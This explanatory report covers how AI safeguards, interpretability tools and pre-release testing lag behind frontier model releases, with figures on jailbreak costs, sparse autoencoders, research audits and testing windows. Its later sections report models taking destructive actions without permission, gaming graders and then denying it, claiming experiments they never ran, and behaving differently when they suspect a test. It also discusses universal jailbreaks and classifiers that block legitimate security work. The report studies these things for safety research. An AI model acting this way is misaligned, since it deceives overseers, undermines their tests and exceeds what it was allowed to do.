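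The nonprofit FAR.AI used publicly documented techniques to run 1,500 attacks on each of four models. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which puts the cost for those two above $14,200. But AISI jailbroke both that summer. The most likely explanation is that these two models stop public techniques but not attacks that experts design for them. An attacker could also use a model that is cheaper to jailbreak.

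Anthropic's paid testers could also adapt their attacks, and they still needed dozens of hours per universal jailbreak. So the 2025 finding doesn't show that all defences are equally weak. A good classifier makes an attack slower and more expensive, and gives the company more time to notice the account behind it. Automation could reduce that advantage. In February 2026, AISI announced a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

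Developers are also automating the search for jailbreaks. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours looking for universal ones in GPT-5.6. Using the best one, the model solved 83% of a set of hacking tasks with the safeguards off, 10% with the first version of the safeguards on, and none after further fixes. OpenAI also worked on fixes for the jailbreaks that AISI had reported, but AISI expected more testing to turn up similar ones.

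### What carries over to the next model

The table converts each lag into generations, again counting one every 130 days.

| Problem | Response | Lag | L/T at 130 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT follows harmful instructions, January 2022 | ChatGPT's refusal training, November 2022 | 10 months | 2.4 |
| Public jailbreaks of ChatGPT, December 2022 | GPT-4's further training, March 2023 | 3 months | 0.8 |
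| Automated attacks, July 2023 | Circuit breakers, June 2024 | 10 months | 2.4 |
| Public jailbreaks of ChatGPT, December 2022 | Classifiers in regular use, May 2025 | 29 months | 6.9 |
| Universal jailbreak in the public challenge, February 2025 | Constitutional Classifiers++, January 2026 | 11 months | 2.6 |
| Flaws in GPT-5.6 found by private testers, from 3 June 2026 | Fixes before launch, 9 July 2026 | Up to 36 days | Up to 0.3 |

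Fixing an existing defence can take less than the 130 days between model generations, but building a new kind takes longer. These delays would matter less if each defence also protected later models.

Some defences, such as classifiers that screen text, can guard a new model with little change. OpenAI released updated versions of GPT-5.6 in August 2026 with the same safeguards as in July, then reused them for the smaller GPT-6 models. Probes need more work because each model has its own activation patterns. OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model.

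Resistance trained into the model itself is less dependable. OpenAI tests it by running a fixed set of jailbreaks with the outside classifiers switched off. On high-risk biology requests, GPT-5.5 resisted 11.5% of attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 5.8%. The next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, resisted 97.3%, though a fixed set of attacks is the easiest kind to train against. OpenAI also retested old jailbreaks on Astra with all safeguards on and found no significant loss of protection.

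New capabilities are a harder problem because somebody has to decide what counts as misuse before a classifier can block it. Hacking is especially difficult, since attackers and defenders often ask for the same things. SecurityBrief UK reports that Anthropic sorts requests into four groups: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Fable 5's classifiers block the first two groups, so they also block penetration testing and other work that security professionals do legitimately.

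Monitoring can be less effective in newer risk areas than in older ones. On difficult test cases for GPT-5.6, OpenAI's monitoring system caught 94.8% of high-risk conversations about biology but 80.6% of those about hacking, the newer area. The two sets of cases may differ in difficulty, so the comparison is only rough.

The models' hacking abilities improved quickly. AISI built a well-protected simulated company network with no deliberate way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to take it over in every attempt, but GPT-6 Astra, released about two months later, succeeded in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI tested both models under the same conditions, with their safeguards switched off, no human defenders on the network, and a configuration error that made the attack easier.

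OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened protections, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It had improved its hacking safeguards at every launch since February. For Astra, it raised the share of hacking jailbreaks that the model itself refuses from 59% to 91.5%.

Misuse can also fail to fit neatly into one category. Militants in northern Yemen used Claude's coding tools to work on guidance software for rockets, according to a Washington Post report that Digital Trends summarises. Claude blocked many of their requests but answered some. The militants failed to develop the weapons.

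Companies don't yet agree on how to judge a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that when a hacker claimed to have broken Fable 5 soon after its launch, Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has since drafted a common scale. It scores how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it works for, and how easy it is to find and use. The scale compares each jailbreak with what existing tools can already do, so its baseline will move, as Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* points out, and a jailbreak rated serious today could score zero in 2028.

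### Why released weights cannot be patched

Classifiers work only if the company controls the computers that run the model. It can then screen every request, fix a jailbreak for all users at once and ban accounts. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, people can download them, run their own copies without the classifiers and cheaply retrain the model to stop refusing requests. The developer can publish a safer version later, but it cannot change or recall the copies people already have, so the safety lag for those copies is permanent.

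The remaining option is to make the model safer before release. Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. AISI tested this on open biological models in October 2026 and found that it worked well without damaging other abilities, but that further training might undo the effect.

*Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that only an open model can truly belong to its user, but concedes that openness removes a way to stop criminals.

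The popularity of open models also limits how long safeguards on closed models can contain a capability. In 2026, AISI found that the leading open models were as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. During this gap, safeguards on closed models can give defenders a head start, which AISI calls an adaptation buffer. If the gap stays the same, open models will match GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities between January and April 2027.

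## Interpretability research on older and smaller models

The probe that helps guard Claude against jailbreaks turns the model's activations, which are its internal numbers, into a single danger score. Interpretability researchers want to know what those numbers represent and how the model uses them. For years they could work this out only for old or tiny models. Anthropic now applies some interpretability tools to new models before release, but the most detailed explanations still cover only small parts of what a model does.

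### From GPT-2 to current models

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang and colleagues explained how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The researchers traced the model's ability to produce it to 26 of its 144 attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between words. Some of these heads detect the repeated name, some suppress it, and others copy the remaining name into the answer. The explanation was unusually complete, but it covered only one grammatical pattern in a model almost four years old.

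Single neurons are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. In October 2023, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* used dictionary learning to break a model's activations into features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. The model had a single layer, and nobody knew whether the method would work on a commercial model. Eight months later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, in the exact version customers were then using. OpenAI did the same for GPT-4 a few weeks afterwards.

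In March 2025, Anthropic's circuit tracing showed how features in Claude 3.5 Haiku affect one another as the model produces an answer. That September, Anthropic included interpretability in its pre-release assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table also lists three pieces of work from 2026, which later paragraphs describe.

| Published | Work | Model studied | Model released | Age at publication | Best model of the day |
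|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2022 | Indirect-object circuit | GPT-2 small | Feb 2019 | 44 months | GPT-3.5 (even GPT-3 had 1,400 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small) |
| Oct 2023 | Dictionary learning | One-layer model built for the study | Never | None | GPT-4, vastly more capable |
| May 2024 | Dictionary learning | Claude 3 Sonnet | Mar 2024 | 11 weeks | GPT-4o, clearly ahead |
| June 2024 | Dictionary learning | GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 15 months | GPT-4o, its successor |
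| Mar 2025 | Circuit tracing | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Oct 2024 | 5 months | Gemini 2.5 Pro, far ahead |
| Sept 2025 | Pre-release assessment | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sept 2025 | Zero | GPT-5, slightly ahead |
| Apr 2026 | Pre-release assessment | Early versions of Claude Mythos Preview | Apr 2026 | Zero | None clearly ahead |
| May 2026 | Natural language autoencoders | Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 3 months | Claude Mythos Preview, clearly ahead |
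| Sept 2026 | Pre-release assessment | Early snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.1 | Sept 2026 | Zero | None clearly ahead |

By this measure the lag has disappeared. But in every study after the first, a company examined its own model, and the studies of the newest models are of a different kind from the GPT-2 study. The methods also developed slowly. Dictionary learning took two years to go from a one-layer model to a pre-release assessment, or 5.6 model generations at 130 days each.

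### How researchers read activations

The usual tool for dictionary learning is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. They run a lot of text through the model and record the activations at one layer. Each activation is a list x of d numbers, and the autoencoder performs two calculations on it:

- f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁) converts x into m feature values, where m is usually much larger than d. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.
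- x̂ = W₂f + b₂ tries to rebuild x from those features.

In the basic version, training adjusts the weights W and b to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λΣfᵢ. The first term penalises bad reconstructions, and the second penalises using many features at once, so a few features have to account for each activation. λ sets the balance between the two terms. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) trained a small SAE for one of Google's Gemma models on 120 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Only about 20 of its 16,000 features were active at a time.

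Features come out of training without names, so researchers work out what each one represents by collecting the texts that activate it most strongly and looking for what they have in common. OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4 had 16 million features, and a person who spent one minute on each would need 30 years without a break, so language models write most of the labels. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows how to test such labels. One model writes a description based on up to ten of the strongest examples and some weaker ones. A second model, given only the description, predicts which of about 100 new excerpts activate the feature. A harder version of the test includes excerpts that activate a similar feature instead.

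A good label still describes only one feature, and the features together don't capture everything in a model's activations. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions of them, performance fell to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power.

Circuit tracing connects features into an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others, and how strongly, for one answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used one to investigate a strange error in Claude Opus 4.6. They gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. In the graph, a feature for "ends in 91", which the model had computed while reading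 the question, outweighed the "ends in 92" feature from the tool's output. The graph gives a satisfying explanation of this single answer. In the 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Anthropic developed natural language autoencoders (NLAs) because SAEs and attribution graphs also take skill to interpret, according to the company's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). An NLA has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a few short passages of text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. Reconstructions are scored by the share of the activations' variance they explain, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average and 1 is perfect. Anthropic's NLAs score 0.6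 to 0.8.

An NLA's text is easy to read but often wrong in its details. For example, when the input is a passage on Korean history, the text may name a source the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust general themes more than specifics, especially when a theme recurs at several points in the text. NLAs also don't reveal the steps of a computation, so the researchers use them to find hypotheses and then test those with other methods.

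### What has to be redone for each model

A new pretraining run produces new weights and new activation patterns, so feature 4,012 in one model's SAE is unrelated to feature 4,012 in another's. Researchers therefore have to record new activations, train a new SAE, label its features and test the labels again. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) describes this as the usual practice, in which researchers build each tool for one model and a finding about that model's internals provides no evidence about any other. Smaller changes can also prompt retraining. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) trained new SAEs for pruned copies of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B, which have some of the original weights removed.

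Larger models take more compute to interpret. An SAE with m features, trained on activations of length d, has about 2md weights, so doubling both quadruples its size. Researchers also have to run the larger model to get the activations. An NLA contains nearly two full copies of the model. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the main stage of NLA training took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors, or about 580 GPU-hours. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that training NLAs may take too much compute to be practical for the largest models, though they did train them for Claude Opus 4.6, Haiku 3.5 and Haiku 4.5.

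Even a few weeks of training would fit into the 130 days between generations. Working out what the results mean is harder to speed up. Crosscoders could save some of this work. A crosscoder is an SAE trained on two or more models at once, so a shared feature needs only one label and researchers can concentrate on new features. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) extends the idea to a whole panel of models.

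Researchers outside the companies can do none of this with a closed model, because a chat window or programming interface returns only text, not activations. They depend on open weights and on the tools that companies choose to publish. Google's *Gemma Scope* (2024) is a free collection of SAEs for the open Gemma 2 models. Small models are also cheaper to study and have more ready-made tools, which helps explain why the 2025 pruning study still used GPT-2, by then six years old. Since the best open models are only months behind the closed ones, outsiders could in principle study much newer models than they usually do.

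Relying on open weights also limits what outside researchers can check. Anthropic released its NLA training code, along with trained NLAs for several open models. Outside researchers can use these to test the method, but not to check what Anthropic reported about Opus 4.6.

### What reaches new models before release

Probes and steering vectors are the fastest tools to build. To make a steering vector for "this is a test", researchers compare the activations from a prompt that states the model is being tested with those from a similar prompt that doesn't. They then add the difference to the model's activations, or subtract it, and watch how the behaviour changes. This method requires no SAE and no labels.

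Anthropic used steering of this kind on Sonnet 4.5. The model often recognised safety tests, so its good behaviour in them was weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. When the researchers suppressed its internal representations of being tested, it misbehaved somewhat more often.

The audit of Opus 4.6 shows how interpretability can lead to a fix before release. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or other languages. The NLA's output suggested that the model had taken the user for a native speaker of that language well before it wrote a foreign word. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect the training data, where they found prompts translated into English with answers still in the original language.

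The researchers also used the NLA to look for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, in cases where Opus 4.6 did not mention it. They examined 50 points in each response and flagged the response if the NLA's text referred to a test at any of them. This flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing tests. It flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model itself never mentioned a test. Nobody can check what a model represents as true, so the researchers tested whether the measure moved in the right direction. It tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic, and it rose when they steered the model towards evaluation awareness. But the measure does not reliably estimate how often the model recognises a test. On one evaluation it showed less awareness than the model had openly expressed.

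For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic monitored activations during training on a large scale for the first time. It trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer about two-thirds of the way through the model and picked out features related to deception, unsafe behaviour and similar concerns. Software flagged training transcripts in which one of these features was unusually active, and people reviewed the worst groups. In one transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the computer for files about how its task would be graded.

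Anthropic also studied why Mythos Preview sometimes took destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Steering the model towards calm, positive emotions made these actions more common, apparently because it deliberated less. Steering it towards frustration or caution made them less common. The company could trace some of the behaviour to particular training data, but struggled to explain the changes by a more general internal mechanism.

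By September 2026, much of this work was automated. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes how a Claude-based investigator with an NLA read transcripts that monitoring had flagged as concerning. In one, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and claimed that the new version won "in my runs". The model had no way to run the game, and the NLA's text at that point described an invented experiment. Anthropic found several patterns of this kind but judged that none indicated significant misalignment.

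All the activations in that analysis came from an early snapshot of Mythos 5.1. The work on Mythos Preview also used various early versions, and Anthropic cautions that the final model may behave differently. So even when research is done before release, some lag remains between the version studied and the version released. This lag may be small, since NLAs seem to work on other versions of the model they were trained for, though Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not study this carefully.

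Anthropic again used interpretability research as one input to its risk assessment of the November models, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Suspicion of being tested also appeared more often in those models' outputs than in those of any other recent Claude model. This makes tools that don't rely on a model's behaviour in tests more valuable, and makes any mistakes in those tools more serious.

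### How well tools and findings transfer

SAEs mostly keep working when the model they were trained on is trained further. *Gemma Scope* found that SAEs trained on Gemma 2 base models worked almost as well on the chat versions as SAEs trained specifically for them. The 2024 unlearning study replaced Gemma-2-2B's real activations with an SAE's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. The loss rose by nearly the same amount on the base model (0.863) as on the chat model (0.886). *DLM-Scope* (2026) found the same at all but the deepest layer of a diffusion language model, a type that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right.

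These averages can hide losses in the features that matter most for safety. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) checked how well SAEs reconstruct the direction in a Gemma chat model's activations that controls refusals. The reconstruction had a cosine similarity to the original of 0.98 with an SAE adapted to chat data and 0.86 with the base model's SAE, where 1 is a perfect match. Yet the two SAEs scored about equally on general measures.

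Probes also seem to keep working after further training. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) took probes from four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, one tuned to follow instructions and one trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The probes still worked even though the activations had shifted. One likely reason is that this kind of training mostly adds new computations and leaves the existing ones in place.

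Transfer between separately trained models is much less reliable. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* tested it on all 110 ordered pairs of 11 models from five families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The researchers ran the same texts through both models in a pair, fitted a linear map from the first model's activations to the second's, and used the map to transfer tools from the first model to the second. On average, a transferred refusal vector had 54% of the effect of one built for the target model. For tools that make answers more accurate, the figure ranged from 16% to 77%. Earlier attempts often did worse, and some transferred directions changed behaviour no more than random ones.

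Another approach describes every activation by its similarity to a fixed set of reference examples, or anchors, which gives different models a common set of coordinates. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) measured probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; guessing gives 50%. Ordinary probes did no better than guessing when moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. On one trivia task, anchored probes lost at most 1.5 points when moved to another model. On mathematics, they predicted from a partly written solution whether the final answer would be right, with an AUROC of 78%, 3.8 points below a probe trained on the same model.

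Transfer between models can work for one task and fail for a closely related one. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved steering vectors that control the language of an answer from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B. For some languages they worked about as well as the larger model's own vectors, and for others they hardly worked at all. A company that wants to reuse a deception probe on its next model would therefore have to test it on that model first, which requires examples of the new model being deceptive.

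All these experiments used open models far smaller than the leading closed ones. Evidence from successive Claude models is scarcer, but in one case the general finding carried over to a newer model while the details of where and how to intervene did not. The 2025 work on Haiku 3.5 found that the model plans its rhymes. Given a first line that ends in "grab it", it represents "rabbit" as a possible ending for the second line before it starts to write that line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of the same plan in Opus 4.6, a much stronger model released more than a year later. They edited the NLA's text to refer to a mouse instead of a rabbit, turned the edit into a steering vector, and got rhymes on "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Replacing the activation outright, a more precise intervention, consistently worked on Haiku 3.5 but failed on Opus 4.6.

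### Whether small models show the behaviour that matters

The rhyming result is a good argument for studying small models. If large models reuse the mechanisms of small ones, researchers can find those mechanisms with less compute and then look for them in each new release. *Less is Enough* (2026) offers some indirect support. It used features from Llama-3.1-8B to find gaps in training data, and data written to fill those gaps improved Mistral and Qwen models as well. Methods have also carried over. The SAEs that Anthropic used on Mythos Preview descend from the one for its one-layer model.

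The opposing argument is that the most worrying behaviour needs a capable model. GPT-2 cannot suspect that it is in a safety test or work out how to fool a grader, but Mythos Preview could. During training, it used a programming shortcut that its instructions forbade, then added a line to its code stating that it hadn't. The NLA's text described this as a way to mislead a grader, though the model's visible output never mentioned doing so. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), similarly argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the models of 2023 were too weak to reveal much about alignment.

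Both arguments can be right, because they concern different behaviours. Rhyming, refusal and factual recall appear in models of many sizes, so studying them in small models is useful. But researchers cannot begin studying behaviour that appears only in a frontier model until that model is in training.

One way around this is to plant a bad motive in an older model and see whether the tools find it. Anthropic's researchers trained a version of Haiku 3.5 to exploit known flaws in reward models and to hide that it was doing so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then gave the model to an automated auditor. With an NLA, the auditor could identify the motive without seeing any of the training data, while SAEs did not reliably help. However, a planted motive may be easier to find than one that develops by itself. Earlier work had also already shown which layer to examine, just before the middle of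 the network, and auditors would lack that guidance with a new model. An NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the network, where Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 also reads, picked up some of the model's odd habits but not the motive behind them.

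## Measured delays in published research and in testing before release

The nine interpretability studies in the previous section are too few to show how far research usually trails the newest models. In 2026, researchers published three larger audits of this delay. They covered only applied evaluations, which test how well AI does tasks in fields such as medicine, law and education, so they don't measure the delay in safety research. Testing before release should avoid such a delay, but outside evaluators often have only about a week with a model.

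### The age of models in published studies

For *Frontier Lag*, the largest audit, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched OpenAlex, a database of scholarly work, for papers on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026. Of 112,303 records, they kept the 18,574 that tested a named model on an applied task and reported a numerical result. They used a language model to extract the details from each title and abstract, and checked its output against a sample they had coded themselves.

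For each paper, they took the strongest model tested and compared it with the strongest model the public could use at the time of the test:

gap = ECI(best model available) − ECI(best model in the paper)

The median gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers whose models have a score, and it grew by 4.07 points a year. For comparison, Gringras and Salahshoor calculated that a major new version of a model gains about 12 points on average.

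The size of the gap depends heavily on when testing is assumed to have taken place. Fewer than one in five of the papers with readable full text gave a test date, so the researchers assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. When they assumed a full year instead, the median gap fell to 3.83 points. It was 3.52 points in the 746 papers that gave a date and could be scored, but those papers are not typical, because medical researchers gave dates far more often than researchers who tested coding. The gap on the day of publication was 14.84 points, and measuring it requires almost no guessing. That figure best describes how old the evidence is when readers get it.

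Slow publishing explains only part of the gap, because researchers also choose weaker models when stronger ones are available. In 4,014 papers, the tested model's developer had released a stronger model within 90 days of it. The median difference between the two was 12.63 points, but most of these papers involved a single pair, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Correcting GPT-4's release date by one day disqualified that pair and lowered the median to 8.54. GPT-4o was still the most common model in papers from early 2026, more than a year and a half after its release. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't investigate why researchers chose these models, but they suggest cost and access as possible reasons.

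Readers can easily miss how old the evidence is, because an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general instead of about the models tested.

In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) measured the lag between the release of the newest model named in a study and the study's publication. They collected 11,628 PubMed records dated January 2023 to June 2026 and could calculate the lag for 5,775 of them. The mean lag rose from 1.33 quarters at the start of 2023 to 6.08 in the second quarter of 2026, or from about four months to eighteen.

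Some of that rise would have happened even if researchers had kept the same habits. When a company stops updating a family of models, the family's last release gets one quarter older every quarter. To separate this ageing from researchers' choices, Bin Tareaf and colleagues wrote the mean lag in quarter t as a weighted average:

L(t) = Σ w(f, t) × ℓ(f, t)

Here w(f, t) is the share of papers whose newest model belongs to family f, and ℓ(f, t) is the mean lag of those papers. The researchers then fixed the shares at their 2023 values and let only the lags within each family change. In this counterfactual, where nobody moves to a newer family, the mean lag would reach 10.92 quarters by mid-2026, growing by 0.753 quarters per quarter instead of the observed 0.329. Moving to newer families therefore offset about 56% of the ageing (1 − 0.329/0.753), which means medical researchers updated their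 models at little more than half the rate needed to keep the lag constant.

The most rigorous studies tested the oldest models. The median randomised trial tested a model released seven quarters earlier, compared with one quarter for the median preprint (a paper posted before peer review). Bin Tareaf and colleagues also divided the models into six generations by release date and counted how many generations each study was behind. Randomised trials were 2.81 generations behind on average, and preprints were 1.73 behind.

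The researchers blame the choice of model more than the slowness of trials. About 62% of trials tested a family that its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still receiving updates, trials were no further behind than preprints. But this comparison includes only 22 trials, and the method makes any difference hard to detect. The researchers matched each study to the family's latest release before publication, regardless of which version the study tested. A slow trial of GPT-4 could therefore show the same lag as a quick preprint. A developer may also stop updating a family while a trial of it is still running, so slowness probably matters more than the researchers conclude.

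The third audit, *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026), coded only 40 studies, all of which appeared in the year to 17 July 2026. The newest model in each study was a median of 281 days old. The median was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints. One study came out three days after acceptance, but its newest model was already about 287 days old. Only three of the 40 studies clearly repeated any of their tests on a successor model. Iacono chose the studies for variety, so these figures do not describe the field as a whole.

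The table converts the results into generations, counting one for every five ECI points or every 130 days.

| Audit | What it compares | Typical gap | Generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gringras and Salahshoor | Best model at publication | 14.84 points | 3.0 |
| Gringras and Salahshoor | Best model at the test date, usually assumed | 10.45 points | 2.1 |
| Gringras and Salahshoor | Best model at the test date, always stated | 3.52 points | 0.7 |
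| Bin Tareaf and colleagues | Age at publication, mid-2026 | 6.08 quarters | 4.3 |
| Iacono, journal articles | Age at publication | 395 days | 3.0 |
| Iacono, preprints | Age at publication | 56 days | 0.4 |

### What this means for safety research

Nobody seems to have published a comparable audit of safety papers. The closest is a 2024 study from the Center for AI Safety, which Gringras and Salahshoor used as a template. It checked whether the claims made for safety benchmarks matched the evidence, but not how old the models were.

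Safety research probably has a shorter publication delay than medicine, because much of it appears as preprints and company reports. But outside safety researchers have the same reasons as anyone else to pick a cheap or familiar model, as the continued use of GPT-2 shows. The audits also measure the delay only up to publication. Work on a fix may only begin once a paper exposes a failure, so the full safety lag can be longer than the ages in the table.

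### How long outside testers had

Companies do not always disclose how long outside evaluators had to test a model before launch. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the public figures, mostly from METR's reports and from system cards, the safety reports companies publish with their models. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, and miclchen checked some of the entries. The table gives the main figures.

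| Model | Launch | Outside testers | Time with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Invited experts | Not stated; recruitment began seven months before launch |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Invited experts | Up to about two and a half months before launch |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
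| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | Three weeks (15 days according to OpenAI) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks, starting four weeks before launch |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI and Apollo Research | A week or less |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
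| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days |

Most of the table's apparent fall from months to days had happened by September 2024. The two oldest entries, unlike the later ones, cover whole testing programmes, and no single expert necessarily had access for that long. METR's access later increased from six days for o1-preview to three weeks for GPT-5. AISI had about a week with each of two Claude models in 2025, then three working days with Opus 4.6.

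Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received its first version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before launch. It decided not to give a formal assessment, because developing the experiments would have taken "a significant amount of time".

Press reports describe a clearer decline in testing time. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time staff and outside groups got for testing from months to days. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers were getting days instead of weeks. Many also had to share a single connection with a usage cap, which they reached before their testing time ended.

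Company disclosures and press reports about testing time are both biased. Many companies let outsiders test a model without publishing how long the testers had. If companies are more willing to disclose long windows than short ones, the public list makes testing look longer than it is. Testers with the shortest windows have the most reason to talk to journalists, so press reports may make it look shorter.

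There are few figures for late 2026. Some of the private testers who found flaws in GPT-5.6 had up to five weeks with it before launch. AISI reported in a letter, described in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, which was released in September. The White House had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. In October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

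Published standards recommend more time than most testers get. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of the most serious risks. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluation from the same year, often recommends the same for substantially new systems. Of the models in the table released after GPT-4o, only GPT-5 comes close to that minimum, and AISI got just 15% of it to test Opus 4.6. Four weeks of testing would still fit easily into the 130 days between generations, but each launch might have to wait up to four weeks, which would put a company at a disadvantage while its rivals release models.

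Outsiders may also test a different model from the one customers get. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* points out that METR examined an early version of the model behind Claude Mythos 5.2, and that this version was better at AI research than the released one. Anthropic was already using a newer model internally when Mythos 5.2 came out.

### Models that recognise tests

A week of testing also reveals less than it used to, because models increasingly recognise tests. In one pre-release evaluation, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested in 96% of episodes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news summary of an AISI report.

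Anthropic uses a stricter measure. An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviews transcripts from an automated audit, and another model scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the audited model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped something it did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) lists the share of transcripts scoring 6 or more as 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. The post's main criticism is that Anthropic barely estimates whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

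Suppose a tester runs a model n times and sees no bad behaviour. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after 1,000 clean runs the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.3%.

Suppose the model suspects a test in a fraction *a* of the runs and always behaves well when it does. Only (1 − *a*)*n* runs then provide evidence about its ordinary behaviour, and the upper limit on its ordinary failure rate becomes 3/((1 − *a*)*n*). If *a* is 0.96, 1,000 clean runs rule out only failure rates above 7.5%. The tester would need 25,000 clean runs to bring the limit back to 0.3%.

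Real models follow this pattern less closely. OpenAI's Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a safety test called "Respecting warnings" and in similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. In 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested. Yet all six obeyed warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

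The explanation seems to be how the models interpreted the test's purpose. When they correctly identified it as a test of respect for warnings, they succeeded 61.3% of the time. When they mistook it for a test of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in the material, which called for the opposite behaviour, they succeeded 22.8% of the time. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports both figures. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases to real ones only roughly and that six models are a small sample. Still, their result means testers cannot correct for evaluation awareness by assuming every score is too good.

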